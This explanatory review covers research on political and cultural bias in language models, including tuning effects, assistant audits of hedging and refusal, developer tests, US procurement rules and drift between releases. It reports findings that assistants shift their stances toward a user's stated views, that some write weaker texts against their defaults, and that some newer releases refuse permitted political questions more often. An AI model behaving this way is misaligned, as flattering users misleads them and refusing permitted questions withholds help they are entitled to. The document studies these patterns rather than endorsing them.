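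The reward model had little influence on Starling's own ranking of countries, which stayed close to the Mistral base model's. Ryan and colleagues suggest that preference training doesn't change opinions on subjects that its prompts don't cover. If so, the reward model's bias toward the United States probably doesn't explain why the tuned models agreed more with Americans on the survey questions.

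### Newer comparisons

The clearest recent evidence of a Western advantage concerns how well models imitate individual people. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, compared the base version of Llama 3.1 70B with three successive stages of Tülu 3. Each model was given short descriptions of survey respondents from 12 countries and answered six World Values Survey questions as each of them. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of the real answers, so a ratio of 1 means the model's answers varied as much as people's did.

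The ratio was 1.22 for the base model, 0.59 after SFT, 0.64 after DPO and 0.60 after reinforcement learning. A gap also opened between Western and other countries. Further training on survey answers widened it. The ratios were then 0.70 to 0.87 for the Western, rich and democratic countries and 0.11 to 0.60 for the rest, with Nigeria lowest. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 had only a small gap at every stage, so the effect may depend on the model. The test doesn't measure which country a model resembles when no one assigns it a persona.

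*The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025), a study of 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, measured, among other things, how close a model's default answers came to each country's average answer, with 1 being an exact match. On 29 sensitive questions about subjects such as gender equality and religious tolerance, Olmo 3 32B scored 0.60 after SFT and 0.67 after DPO, and reinforcement learning left the score unchanged. Preference training therefore did not move the model's answers further from public opinion in these countries. Some of the improvement could come from the model declining more of the questions. The comparison also didn't include American answers, so it can't show whether training favoured American opinion over opinion in these countries.

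Zahraei and colleagues also tested three models from the Gulf: ALLaM from Saudi Arabia, Fanar from Qatar and Jais 2 from the United Arab Emirates. They list base versions only for Olmo 3 and Llama 3.1, so the Gulf results do not isolate the effect of tuning.

Tuning also affects how models weigh cultural norms against personal preferences, but not in the same direction for every model. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), tuned Llama gave more weight to personal preferences than its base version did, and Qwen moved slightly the same way. DeepSeek and Mistral moved towards following cultural norms, and Mistral, whose developer is French, moved furthest. Tuning therefore did not make all four models more individualistic, which is the change one might expect from a Western influence.

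### Possible causes of the shift

English pretraining text could explain why finished models resemble Western publics, but it doesn't easily explain a change after pretraining. It could if the base models already leaned Western but their near-even answers hid this until tuning made it visible. Ryan and colleagues' results are compatible with that explanation.

The location of human raters is a weaker explanation for these models. Three of the four models tuned on Llama 2 and Mistral learned from GPT-4's judgments, and Yi Chat shifted without any preference training. American raters could still have influenced the models indirectly, through GPT-4 or through answers written by other OpenAI models. But the raters for the Anthropic model were mostly North American, and more RLHF did not make its answers noticeably more American.

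English prompts can't produce the shift by themselves, since Ryan and colleagues used them both before and after tuning. They could make it look larger if mostly English tuning data changed English answers more than others. The evidence on languages gives this only limited support:

- When Durmus and colleagues asked their questions in Russian, the model's answers still resembled American opinion more than Russian opinion.
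- Zahraei and colleagues found that asking in Arabic, Persian or Turkish lowered the match with local opinion by 0.05 on average. Weaker language skills could account for the drop.
- In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025), researchers deliberately tuned two multilingual models to the left or right. On most policy issues, opinions shifted by similar amounts in all the languages they tested.
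- Bladon and Bent found that switching from English to Chinese prompts did not move tuned models towards China significantly more than it moved their base versions.

A general move towards secular and liberal answers fits the survey results best. A model that becomes more permissive on the alcohol question will agree more with respondents in the United States, Germany and Australia, and its agreement will fall most with those in Jordan and Nigeria. Llama 2's changes across all 245 questions follow a similar order. It agreed more with Americans than with respondents elsewhere, and that lead grew by 6.0 points over Nigeria, 4.2 over Jordan and 1.7 over China. A general liberal shift would also explain why the Anthropic model gave more liberal answers than Americans do, and why Yi moved away from Chinese opinion after training on Chinese text.

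Some separate evidence points to a general shift in values. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared four pairs of base and tuned models on benevolence, agreeableness and universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and of nature). Scores rose after tuning in 11 of 12 comparisons. However, a second measure of the same models' values did not consistently change in the same way, so the questionnaires may partly reflect a learned way of answering. Concern for others also differs from secular or liberal opinion, and the evidence for that explanation remains indirect.

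### How to separate the explanations

The most useful questions would be those on which Americans are more religious or traditional than people in another country, such as Germany or China. A tuned model's answers should move towards the American ones if tuning passes on American opinion, and towards the other country's if tuning makes models more secular and liberal in general.

Researchers could then vary the suspected causes separately. They would take one base model trained mostly on English and another trained mostly on Chinese, and give both the same SFT. American, Jordanian and Nigerian raters would judge the same pairs of answers in their own languages, and each group's ratings would be used to train a separate copy of each model. PRISM's ratings would not work here because its participants rated answers from their own conversations, all in English. The researchers would test every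 copy before and after each stage, in all the languages involved.

If pretraining is responsible, the results should differ mainly between the two base models. If the raters are responsible, copies trained on Jordanian ratings should agree more with Jordanians than copies trained on American ratings do. If the prompt language matters most, the same copy should give different answers in English and Arabic. A general liberal shift would appear in all the copies, regardless of who rated the answers.

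A cheaper experiment could use the method of *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), which tunes models towards either end of a cultural scale with SFT, DPO or RLHF. Researchers could train one copy of a model to give individualist answers and another to give collectivist ones, without mentioning any country, and test both on the seven countries' surveys. If the individualist copy agreed more with Americans relative to Jordanians, Chinese and Nigerians, and the collectivist copy agreed less, this would show that a general change in values can produce the pattern without any American raters.

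## Hedging, neutrality and refusal in released assistants

Most of the tests described so far made a model pick from a list or answer as somebody else. People who use ChatGPT or Claude ask questions in their own words, and the assistant doesn't have to choose a side. If someone asks whether abortion should be legal, the assistant may refuse to answer, for instance by saying that it has no views. It may instead list the arguments on both sides without taking a side, or it may state a view. It may also give only the arguments for legal abortion without presenting them as its own, which is called one-sided framing.

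An average political-lean score hides these differences. Researchers typically score a refusal as 5 on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). An assistant that refuses everyone therefore averages 5, as does one that answers 8 to liberals and 2 to conservatives.

Three recent studies looked at what assistants write when they are free to hedge. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) asked six assistants for their views in conversation. *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) had eight models write essays, stories and other texts about political issues. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased* (Schaul, 2026), for the Washington Post, put short questions to six models. The studies classify answers differently, so a "refusal" in one may be a "neutral" answer in another.

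| Type of answer | Timoneda | Röttger and colleagues | Schaul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Refusal | Refusal | No category reported |
| Both sides listed, none endorsed | Refusal | Neutral | Both sides |
| One-sided framing | Position, if the answer treats one side as simply correct | For or against | Left only or right only |
| Stated view | Position | For or against | Left only or right only |

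### Asking for a view on abortion

Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations, with a script playing the user. On abortion, the scripted user chatted for seven turns and revealed one of five views, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The user then asked "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer. Only the user's stated views changed between scripts. In other conversations, the user asked the question straight away. Timoneda ran each combination of assistant, topic and user 50 times. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged all the answers, including their own, and the main results held with either judge alone.

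| Assistant | Answers without a position | Average position, range across types of user | Shift towards the user per step of identity | Answers behind the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 | 0.79 | 649 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 | 1.53 | 178 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 | 0.43 | 135 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 | 0.73 | 122 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | not given | 0.30 | 65 |
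| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | none | none | 0 |

GPT-5.5 nearly always took a position, Grok 4.3 rarely did, and Gemma never did. GPT-5.5 told strongly liberal users that abortion should be legal in nearly all cases and offered strongly conservative users a compromise, so it moved towards both groups but agreed only with the liberals. When Grok 4.3 took a position, it did roughly the reverse.

Claude withheld a position on abortion in 97% of its answers to most users but gave one in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users. Some of those answers favoured legal abortion and others opposed it. The reason for this unequal treatment is unclear. Earlier in the same conversations, Claude had argued for exceptions such as rape and ectopic pregnancy, so it may have been objecting to an absolute ban, and the liberal script contained no closely equivalent position.

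The shifts are less certain for the assistants that seldom took a position. Timoneda tested the shifts by assuming that every withheld answer was the one least favourable to the finding. Only GPT-5.5's shift on abortion passed this very demanding test.

An assistant can also take a side before anyone asks for its view. When asked directly, DeepSeek and Mistral withheld a position in about three quarters of their answers. But DeepSeek's replies to the user's fourth and last statement about abortion averaged 2.92 with strongly conservative users and 6.91 with strongly liberal ones, and Mistral's averaged 3.65 and 8.26. Timoneda had not planned this analysis in advance, but it suggests that a test that records only the final answer would miss much of what these users read.

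### When assistants stop hedging

The same assistants were much less guarded about pineapple on pizza, which Timoneda included as a topic with nothing at stake. All six moved towards the user's taste. Claude's average score for pineapple was 4.5 with users who disliked it and 8.2 with users who liked it. Timoneda concludes that the assistants hold back on politics as a matter of policy, not because they are unable to take a position. This fits GPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, which took a position on pizza in at least 94% of their answers, but it fits Mistral less well, since Mistral still withheld a position 58% of the time.

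The result also doesn't show that developers chose each pattern. A model can learn to decline from its training examples, as Llama did when Bhatia and colleagues trained it on GPT-3.5's conversations. And withholding a view doesn't prove that a model has no lean, since Tam found that Llama 3.1's hidden states still separate the two parties' language when its prose is balanced.

On climate change, GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave sceptics and believers almost the same answer, at or near 10 on a scale where 10 is the scientific consensus. Gemma followed the consensus when it took a position, but it took none in nearly half of its answers to sceptics. Grok averaged 6.78 with strong sceptics, and in between a fifth and a third of its answers to sceptics, it said that warming is mostly natural and the threat exaggerated.

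Timoneda treats this as Grok accommodating sceptics, which can be at most part of the explanation. Grok averaged only 8.35 even with users who strongly accepted the science, compared with 9.64 when the user opened with the question. Something about the longer conversation seems to have lowered its score whatever the user's views.

An assistant's behaviour on one topic does not reliably predict its behaviour on another. All six assistants condemned Nazism, even to a user who sympathised with it. They differed from one another on Catalan independence, as they had on abortion, but some behaved differently on the two topics. On independence, Claude withheld a position in 96% of its answers whatever the user's views, while DeepSeek mostly answered and shifted towards the user's view. Grok opposed independence with every type of user. It was also the only assistant whose answers on gun control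 followed the user's views on abortion, although the user had said nothing about guns.

### Slant in essays and stories

Users often want an assistant to write a text, not give its opinion. Röttger and colleagues took 3,916 writing requests from real conversations with chatbots, such as "write a blog about", and removed the subject from each. They combined these templates with 212 political issues, each worded neutrally, positively and negatively, which gave 2.49 million prompts. They tested eight models on prompts from 1,000 of the templates and collected five answers per prompt. Another model rated the answers on a five-point scale from entirely favourable to entirely unfavourable and labelled refusals separately. The eight models date from 2024, so the results describe an earlier generation of assistants.

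With neutral wording, GPT-4o-mini took the same stance in at least half of its texts on 180 of the 212 issues. That stance was neutral on 69 of these issues and mostly or entirely one-sided on the other 111. Röttger and colleagues count 25 issues, such as domestic violence and white supremacy, on which people may want consistently negative texts. Even if all 25 are among the 111, 86 one-sided issues remain. Texts on the ethics of abortion were usually neutral, while texts on gender-inclusive language and on cutting carbon emissions were favourable.

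These models almost never refused when the wording was neutral. Measuring only refusal rates would have revealed little of their lean, which appeared in the texts they wrote.

Models can also hedge when a user has asked for only one side. When asked for a favourable text, GPT-4o-mini usually complied on 167 issues, but on 77 of those it typically included some drawbacks. The more favourably it wrote about an issue by default, the less often it produced a wholly unfavourable text on request (correlation −0.65). A user arguing against the model's default therefore tends to get a weaker essay than one arguing for it.

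The researchers could compare the models with American voters on 20 issues, using voters' answers to the same questions on the website iSideWith. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 17 of the 20. Some of the models' texts were more one-sided than Democratic opinion. For example, the models consistently opposed the death penalty, while Democrats were about evenly split. The voters were volunteers, and the 20 issues are not a representative sample of American politics.

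The eight models had very similar slants. They differed most clearly on China, where the largest Qwen model usually wrote favourably about the country's political system and the others were more negative. Röttger and colleagues could not establish what caused the partisan lean, but say it could be a side effect of general norms such as fairness, as Hagendorff argues.

### Answers in thirty words

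Schaul's audit, published in June 2026, tested newer models on American political questions written by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford. A reporter read each answer and recorded whether it contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning one or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers. The figure was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave both sides in the other 93%. Even Arya, a model the right-wing platform Gab markets as conservative, gave only left-leaning arguments half the time.

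These percentages are all consistent with a total of 30 questions. If that was the total, Claude and Grok differ by only one answer. The difference between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is far too large to be due to chance. The shares stayed fairly stable when Schaul asked each question five times and had another model sort the answers.

However, the instructions probably made the answers more one-sided. They limited each answer to 30 words, which left little room for a second argument, and prohibited the first person, which made it awkward to say "I don't take a position". An Anthropic spokesperson objected that most people don't use Claude this way. OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided answers.

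Claude's results may differ so much between the two audits because the formats and topics differ. The same version took no position in any answer on abortion when Timoneda's user revealed nothing, but it gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of Schaul's short answers. GPT-5.5 took sides readily in both audits, so the finding that it hedges less than its rivals is more secure.

Neither audit fully reproduces what people see in an app. Schaul queried the models through their developers' programming interfaces, as Timoneda did for GPT, Claude and Grok. Apps usually add a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), and Anthropic reports that its system prompt can substantially change Claude's political answers.

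### What developers train and test for

Both OpenAI and Anthropic say they want assistants that don't favour a side, but they define this differently. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another when the user has not asked for that
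- refusing a political question without a valid reason

OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. GPT-5 thinking, one of the models tested, graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1. The older models scored as high as 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Strongly worded liberal questions produced the most biased answers. Similarly, GPT-5.5 agreed more readily with liberals in Timoneda's conversations.

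OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes non-political responses, such as recipes and computer code. If one response in 100 concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines its aim as "political even-handedness", meaning that opposing viewpoints get equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. The test used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as one to argue for the Democratic position on healthcare and one to argue for the Republican position. A model scores badly if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

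Anthropic also publishes some of the traits it has rewarded through reinforcement learning since early 2024. One is answering so that nobody could identify Claude as liberal or conservative, and another is discussing abortion or gun control without giving an opinion. This is direct evidence that one developer rewards hedged answers in post-training, although it doesn't show how much of Claude's hedging comes from these traits.

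A model can pass Anthropic's paired-request test and still favor one political side. For example, it might write equally good essays for both sides on request but give only left-leaning arguments when asked a neutral question. The test also doesn't measure whether an assistant treats conservative and liberal users alike over a long conversation. Anthropic's refusal rates of 3% to 5% for Claude don't contradict Timoneda's 92%, because Anthropic mostly asked for help with a task and did not count a balanced answer as a refusal.

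Another weakness of self-assessment is that the developer picks the definition, the questions and the grader, and may train the model towards the same definition. As a partial safeguard, Anthropic published its questions and grading instructions. It also reports that GPT-5 agreed with Claude's judgment of even-handedness on 92% of the pairs it checked, compared with 85% agreement in a similar test with human raters. But two models can agree because they make the same mistakes. The comparison between companies was also uneven, since Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without theirs. Llama 4's low score is the least certain because the two graders disagreed most about that model, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*.

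Both companies have since updated their guidance. OpenAI's Model Spec of December 2025, which sets out how its models should behave, has a section on politics under the headings "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits". Anthropic published a new "constitution" for Claude in January 2026. Timoneda points out that neither the Model Spec nor Anthropic's post on even-handedness explains how an assistant should treat a user whose politics it has inferred.

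### The American procurement rules

Political neutrality is now also a condition of selling language models to the US government. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). Its examples of bias include a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. The order applies only to models the government buys.

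Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, issued the detailed guidance in December 2025 as *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It requires models to be truthful, which includes acknowledging uncertainty where evidence is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be ideologically neutral, and the guidance forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

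The word "intentionally" could let a developer argue that its model's left lean came from the pretraining text, or was a side effect of training it to avoid harm, and so was not encoded on purpose. The guidance sets no test score for deciding this. Agencies must at least collect a usage policy, a summary of the model's training and evaluation, user guides and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask about post-training, system prompts and the results of bias tests. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract.

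*In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, concludes that the guidance mainly requires disclosure and bans no particular model. Lawfare criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts "a free pass". The second criticism is slightly overstated, since Vought tells agencies to amend existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before extending them.

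Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) issued mandatory instructions on 8 May, under the same title as Vought's guidance. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole government, proposed a standard clause in March but then postponed it, as GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reports.

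The March draft would have required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a model followed the two principles. A June draft drops that qualification and requires them to ensure it, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The clause was still a proposal on 3 August 2026, the date of the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). Vought's guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

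### Fairness to users or false balance

People who favour neutrality argue that an assistant used by millions should not push people towards one side. Anthropic says that a model which argues better for some views than for others fails to respect users' independence. Andrew Hall of Stanford told Schaul that people in his team's survey of 10,000 Americans preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party. This shows which answers people like and trust, but those answers may not be accurate.

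Critics reply that giving both sides can mislead when one side has a much better case. The Decoder notes that some of the right-leaning positions in Schaul's test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. Only Gemini, the most balanced model, offered an argument for using the US military to conquer new territory, namely that it could strengthen the economy. Schaul writes that many scholars consider neutrality impossible, because a middle position is still a position and tends to benefit the stronger side. Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan told Schaul that neutrality is only one value among several, and that she worries more about harm to vulnerable people.

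The objection that neutrality creates false balance is strong for the causes of climate change, but it doesn't justify most of the one-sided answers Schaul found. GPT-5.5 endorsed abolishing the electoral college, higher taxes on the wealthy and single-payer health care. Evidence is relevant to all three, but people also "have to add [their] values on top" of the facts, as Hall says of most political questions.

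Assistants can already treat settled facts and questions of value differently. In Timoneda's conversations, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral stated the climate consensus to everyone and usually withheld a position on abortion. Many disputes involve both facts and values. A debate over a carbon tax, for example, includes the largely factual question of whether the tax reduces emissions and the value question of whether the reduction is worth the cost to drivers. An assistant could answer the first plainly and give the competing arguments on the second.

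Someone still has to decide which questions are settled, and that decision can itself lean politically. Few people would object to a consistently negative essay on domestic violence, but people would probably disagree about whether an essay on cutting carbon emissions should be as one-sided.

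## How measured opinions change from one release to the next

Schaul and Timoneda tested particular versions of each assistant, and developers replace those versions every few months. If the next version answers differently, the developer may have pretrained it on a new corpus or changed its post-training. Timoneda points out that rerunning post-training with new preference data and guidelines costs less than retraining the whole model. Pretraining and post-training both change the model's weights, but the developer may instead have kept the weights and rewritten the system prompt, or changed the web search and filters around the model. The same assistant may also answer differently because the test changed.

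### Telling a real shift from noise

A model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, so researchers need to know how much one version's answers vary before comparing it with the next. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) found large changes in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023. It also measured how often the same version gave inconsistent answers, which was 2.8% and 7.0% of the time, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). GPT-4 changed partly because it followed instructions less well. That alone could alter the score on a political questionnaire, because the model might ignore the instruction to pick an option.

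A model's name doesn't always identify a fixed version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a test by Kirgis and colleagues, who queried ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test. OpenAI also offers dated snapshots, and Timoneda used one from 23 April 2026 for GPT-5.5.

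Users of consumer apps have no such choice. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) tested five chatbot configurations for 30 days in September and October 2026, asking each to score 40 presidential actions from −5 (harmful) to +5 (beneficial). Scores from two runs of the same configuration on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average.

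On 27 September, Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new interface. The chatbot's average absolute score fell from 3.20 to 2.50 and stayed near there. Claude Opus 5 also gave more neutral scores on five days in the week before Anthropic released Opus 5.5, then returned to normal. Anthropic had published no change to the model's system prompt, and Vasilyev could not find the cause. Someone who compared Opus 5 on one of those days with Opus 5.5 a week later might have attributed to the new release a change that also occurred in Opus 5.

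Scores from two releases are comparable only if the test stays the same. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave the Political Compass Test to eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models in 300 configurations each. The wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly affected the scores. In their design, random answers average out at the centre of the compass, so a new version that answers more erratically can look more moderate.

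Changing the type of question between releases can also make models' opinions seem to shift. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) found that models agreed most with left-wing politicians on a Swiss policy questionnaire but voted like centrists on 48 real referendums. If a researcher gave the questionnaire to an old model and the referendums to a new one, the new model would seem to have moved to the centre.

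A fair comparison between releases uses dated model versions, the same prompts and settings, and the same judge. It also repeats each question often enough to measure the noise in each version's answers.

### Small shifts at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

Every week for 36 weeks, *Changing Tunes* asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 200 questions about regulatory changes. The answers generally stayed neutral but drifted slightly to the right. The shifts varied by topic and model, and often coincided with new releases. The models also hedged more over time.

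More hedging could produce some of that drift. Suppose a left-leaning answer scores −1, a neutral one 0 and a right-leaning one +1. A model that gives 30 left-leaning, 10 right-leaning and 60 neutral answers averages −0.20. If a later version gives 15 left-leaning, 5 right-leaning and 80 neutral answers, the average rises to −0.10. The score moves to the right even though three quarters of the answers that take a side lean left in both versions.

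Yifei Liu, Yuang Panwang and Chao Gu reported a rightward shift in OpenAI's models in *"Turning right"?* (*Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*, 2025). ChatGPT still seemed to lean left on many issues, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT's Political Views Are Shifting Right, a New Analysis Finds*. PsyPost says that a model's answers depend on both its training material and the developer's instructions, and a change in the answers alone isn't enough to tell which of these OpenAI changed. The study covers only OpenAI's models.

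An earlier comparison, *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024), found less movement between OpenAI's models. It gave each model the Political Compass Test 100 times, and both scored in the libertarian-left quadrant. The two results don't conflict, because a model can move a good deal within that quadrant.

In 2025, Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* repeated a 2024 test by Rozado, using his exact prompts. Of the five mainstream chatbots tested, only Grok had moved noticeably to the right. Brookings asked each question three times and used the most frequent answer, a method too coarse to rule out a drift as small as the one in *Changing Tunes*. Its clearest finding about a new release was that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer far more often than Sonnet 4, even after repeated requests. Sonnet 4 had regularly chosen an option and added context.

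Refusals can also change between releases. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) describes AI Watchman, the pair's project that sends models the same queries every week. It detected a possible rise in GPT-4.1's refusals of queries about Israel in August 2025. A month later, GPT-5 refused more queries about abortion, then returned to its usual rate within a week. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) followed 12 models for more than 100 days. According to Vasilyev's summary, it found abrupt changes, some of which coincided with known updates while others had no known explanation.

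### Grok's system prompt in 2025

xAI's leaders presented Grok as an alternative to assistants they considered too "woke". After an early audit found that it leaned left, the company promised in 2023 to make it more neutral, as Timoneda recounts.

Several later changes were to Grok's system prompt. In February 2025, Grok briefly blocked answers saying that Elon Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an unapproved prompt change by a former OpenAI employee. In July, xAI told Grok to assume that some information from the media is biased. Fortune (2025) reports that users then complained of a tilt to the right, and that Grok told one of them that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental".

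Musk also intervened over individual answers. When Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, he replied, "Sorry for this idiotic response. Will fix in the morning." The version released the next day named low birth rates instead, according to Brookings.

The New York Times measured the effect of such changes with 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* explains that the reporters recreated earlier versions of Grok by sending the old system prompts through xAI's programming interface. By 11 July 2025, the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy, according to FlowingData (2025). About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

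The instructions behind Grok's rightward shift included one to be "politically incorrect". The Decoder reports that xAI rolled back some changes after Grok produced extreme or offensive statements. Later changes brought Grok's answers closer to neutral again, according to Digital Watch's *Musk’s influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate*.

A new system prompt can change a model's answers even when its weights stay the same. If xAI restored the old prompt, the old answers would return, apart from random variation. A shift caused by a prompt is therefore not evidence of what the model learned in pretraining or post-training.

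Brookings thinks fine-tuning most likely caused Grok's shift. The Times's test doesn't support that explanation, because replaying old prompts on the same model shows only the effect of the prompts. xAI may well have changed the weights too, but showing this would require running different weights with the same prompt.

Prompts can also interfere with the tests themselves. A 2025 version of Grok's prompt, quoted in *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026), allowed the model to ignore a user's demand for a particular format on subjective political questions. That could change its results on a multiple-choice test without affecting what it writes in ordinary conversation. Brookings's results also depended on the test used. Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass Test, but Pew's Political Typology Quiz still classed it as an "establishment liberal".

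### Grok 3 and Grok 4.3

Timoneda compared Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 using the same scripted conversations about abortion. He had saved 250 conversations with Grok 3 from February 2026, and he repeated the scripts with Grok 4.3 in July. Each conversation has three answers, which gives 150 answers for each type of user. The stance scores cover only answers that took a position, and they use the same scale as before, on which 10 means abortion should be legal in all cases.

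| User's stated view | Grok 3, share answering | Grok 3, mean stance (answers) | Grok 4.3, share answering | Grok 4.3, mean stance (answers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 23% | 9.24 (34) | 29% | 4.41 (44) |
| Moderately liberal | 29% | 5.05 (44) | 15% | 5.05 (22) |
| Undecided | 0% | none (0) | 7% | 3.30 (10) |
| Moderately conservative | 13% | 1.90 (20) | 33% | 3.58 (50) |
| Strongly conservative | 1% | 0.00 (2) | 16% | 0.83 (24) |

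Across all users, the mean stance of the answers that took a position fell from about 5.7 for Grok 3 to 3.6 for Grok 4.3. Part of this fall came from a change in which users got these answers. Conservative users received 22% of them from Grok 3 and 49% from Grok 4.3. With Grok 3's mix of users, Grok 4.3's mean would have been about 4.5. By this calculation, roughly 60% of the fall came from changes in what Grok told users, and the rest came from the change in mix.

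Timoneda concludes that Grok 4.3 leans significantly more conservative than the earlier release and no longer accommodates liberals. The strongest evidence is that its answers to strongly liberal users moved from near the top of the scale to just below the middle. But its answers to moderately conservative users became less restrictive, and the mean for moderately liberal users did not change. Grok 4.3 therefore moved away from the user's side in one liberal group and one conservative group.

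An average that counts refusals as 5 hides most of this, since it only fell from 5.10 to 4.72.

Some combinations of model and user type have too few positions to compare. Grok 3 took only two positions with strongly conservative users and none with undecided ones. Of Grok 3's 100 positions, 84 came only after the user had pressed twice, compared with 82 of 150 for Grok 4.3. GPT-5.5 was the only judge, and abortion was the only topic. The February conversations were not part of the preregistered study.

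The comparison can't show why Grok changed. Timoneda used xAI's programming interface, which normally leaves out the app's system prompt, so new weights are a more likely explanation here than in the Times's test. Whether xAI intended the result is unknown. According to Timoneda, Grok 3 is no longer available to query, so researchers can't extend the comparison to other topics.

### Llama 4 and the missing earlier test

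Meta has also said it wants to change how its models handle politics. Metaxa and Engler quote its Llama team as aiming to "remove bias from our AI models" and to have Llama explain both sides of contentious issues. Checking whether Llama 4 met these goals requires comparing it with earlier Llama models.

Outside tests give reason for doubt but don't make that comparison. In Anthropic's test, described in the previous section, Llama 4 scored lowest for even-handedness. Khetan and Khetan had eight models act out 20 political scenarios and scored them from −100 (right) to 100 (left). Their Llama model scored furthest left, at 38.64, while Grok scored −7.81, which was not significantly different from zero. However, the judges gave a deliberately balanced answer 15.5, so zero isn't neutral on this scale.

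Because Meta publishes Llama's weights, researchers could still ask Llama 3 and Llama 4 the same questions without a system prompt. That would separate changes in the models from changes in their system prompts.

### A common direction or separate decisions

If developers were all moving their assistants the same way, successive releases should show a similar pattern on the same test. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) offers a partial check by scoring how consistent models' sentiment and helpfulness are across pairs of politically opposed prompts. The score measures equal treatment and doesn't show whether a model leans left or right.

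| Developer | Consistency score, selected releases from older to newer |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o 40.4%, GPT-4.1 47.2%, GPT-5 64.7%, GPT-5.2 43.0%, GPT-5.5 57.2% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus 36.5%, Opus 4.1 44.4%, Opus 4.6 48.3%, Opus 4.7 51.8% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro 62.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 56.6% |
| xAI | Grok 3 54.4%, Grok 4 50.5%, Grok 4.1 Fast 67.5%, Grok 4.3 48.4% |

Claude's scores rose over these releases, while OpenAI's and xAI's went up and down. GPT-5.2 lost nearly all of the gain that GPT-5 had made over GPT-4o. Newer models are therefore not reliably more even-handed.

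*Changing Tunes* reports a small rightward drift at three companies, which is the best evidence for a common direction, though increased hedging may account for part of it. The larger changes differ by company. xAI repeatedly rewrote Grok's instructions, and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 refused questions that Sonnet 4 had answered. Separate product decisions explain these differences better than an industry-wide move to the right, although outsiders can seldom tell which changes a developer intended.
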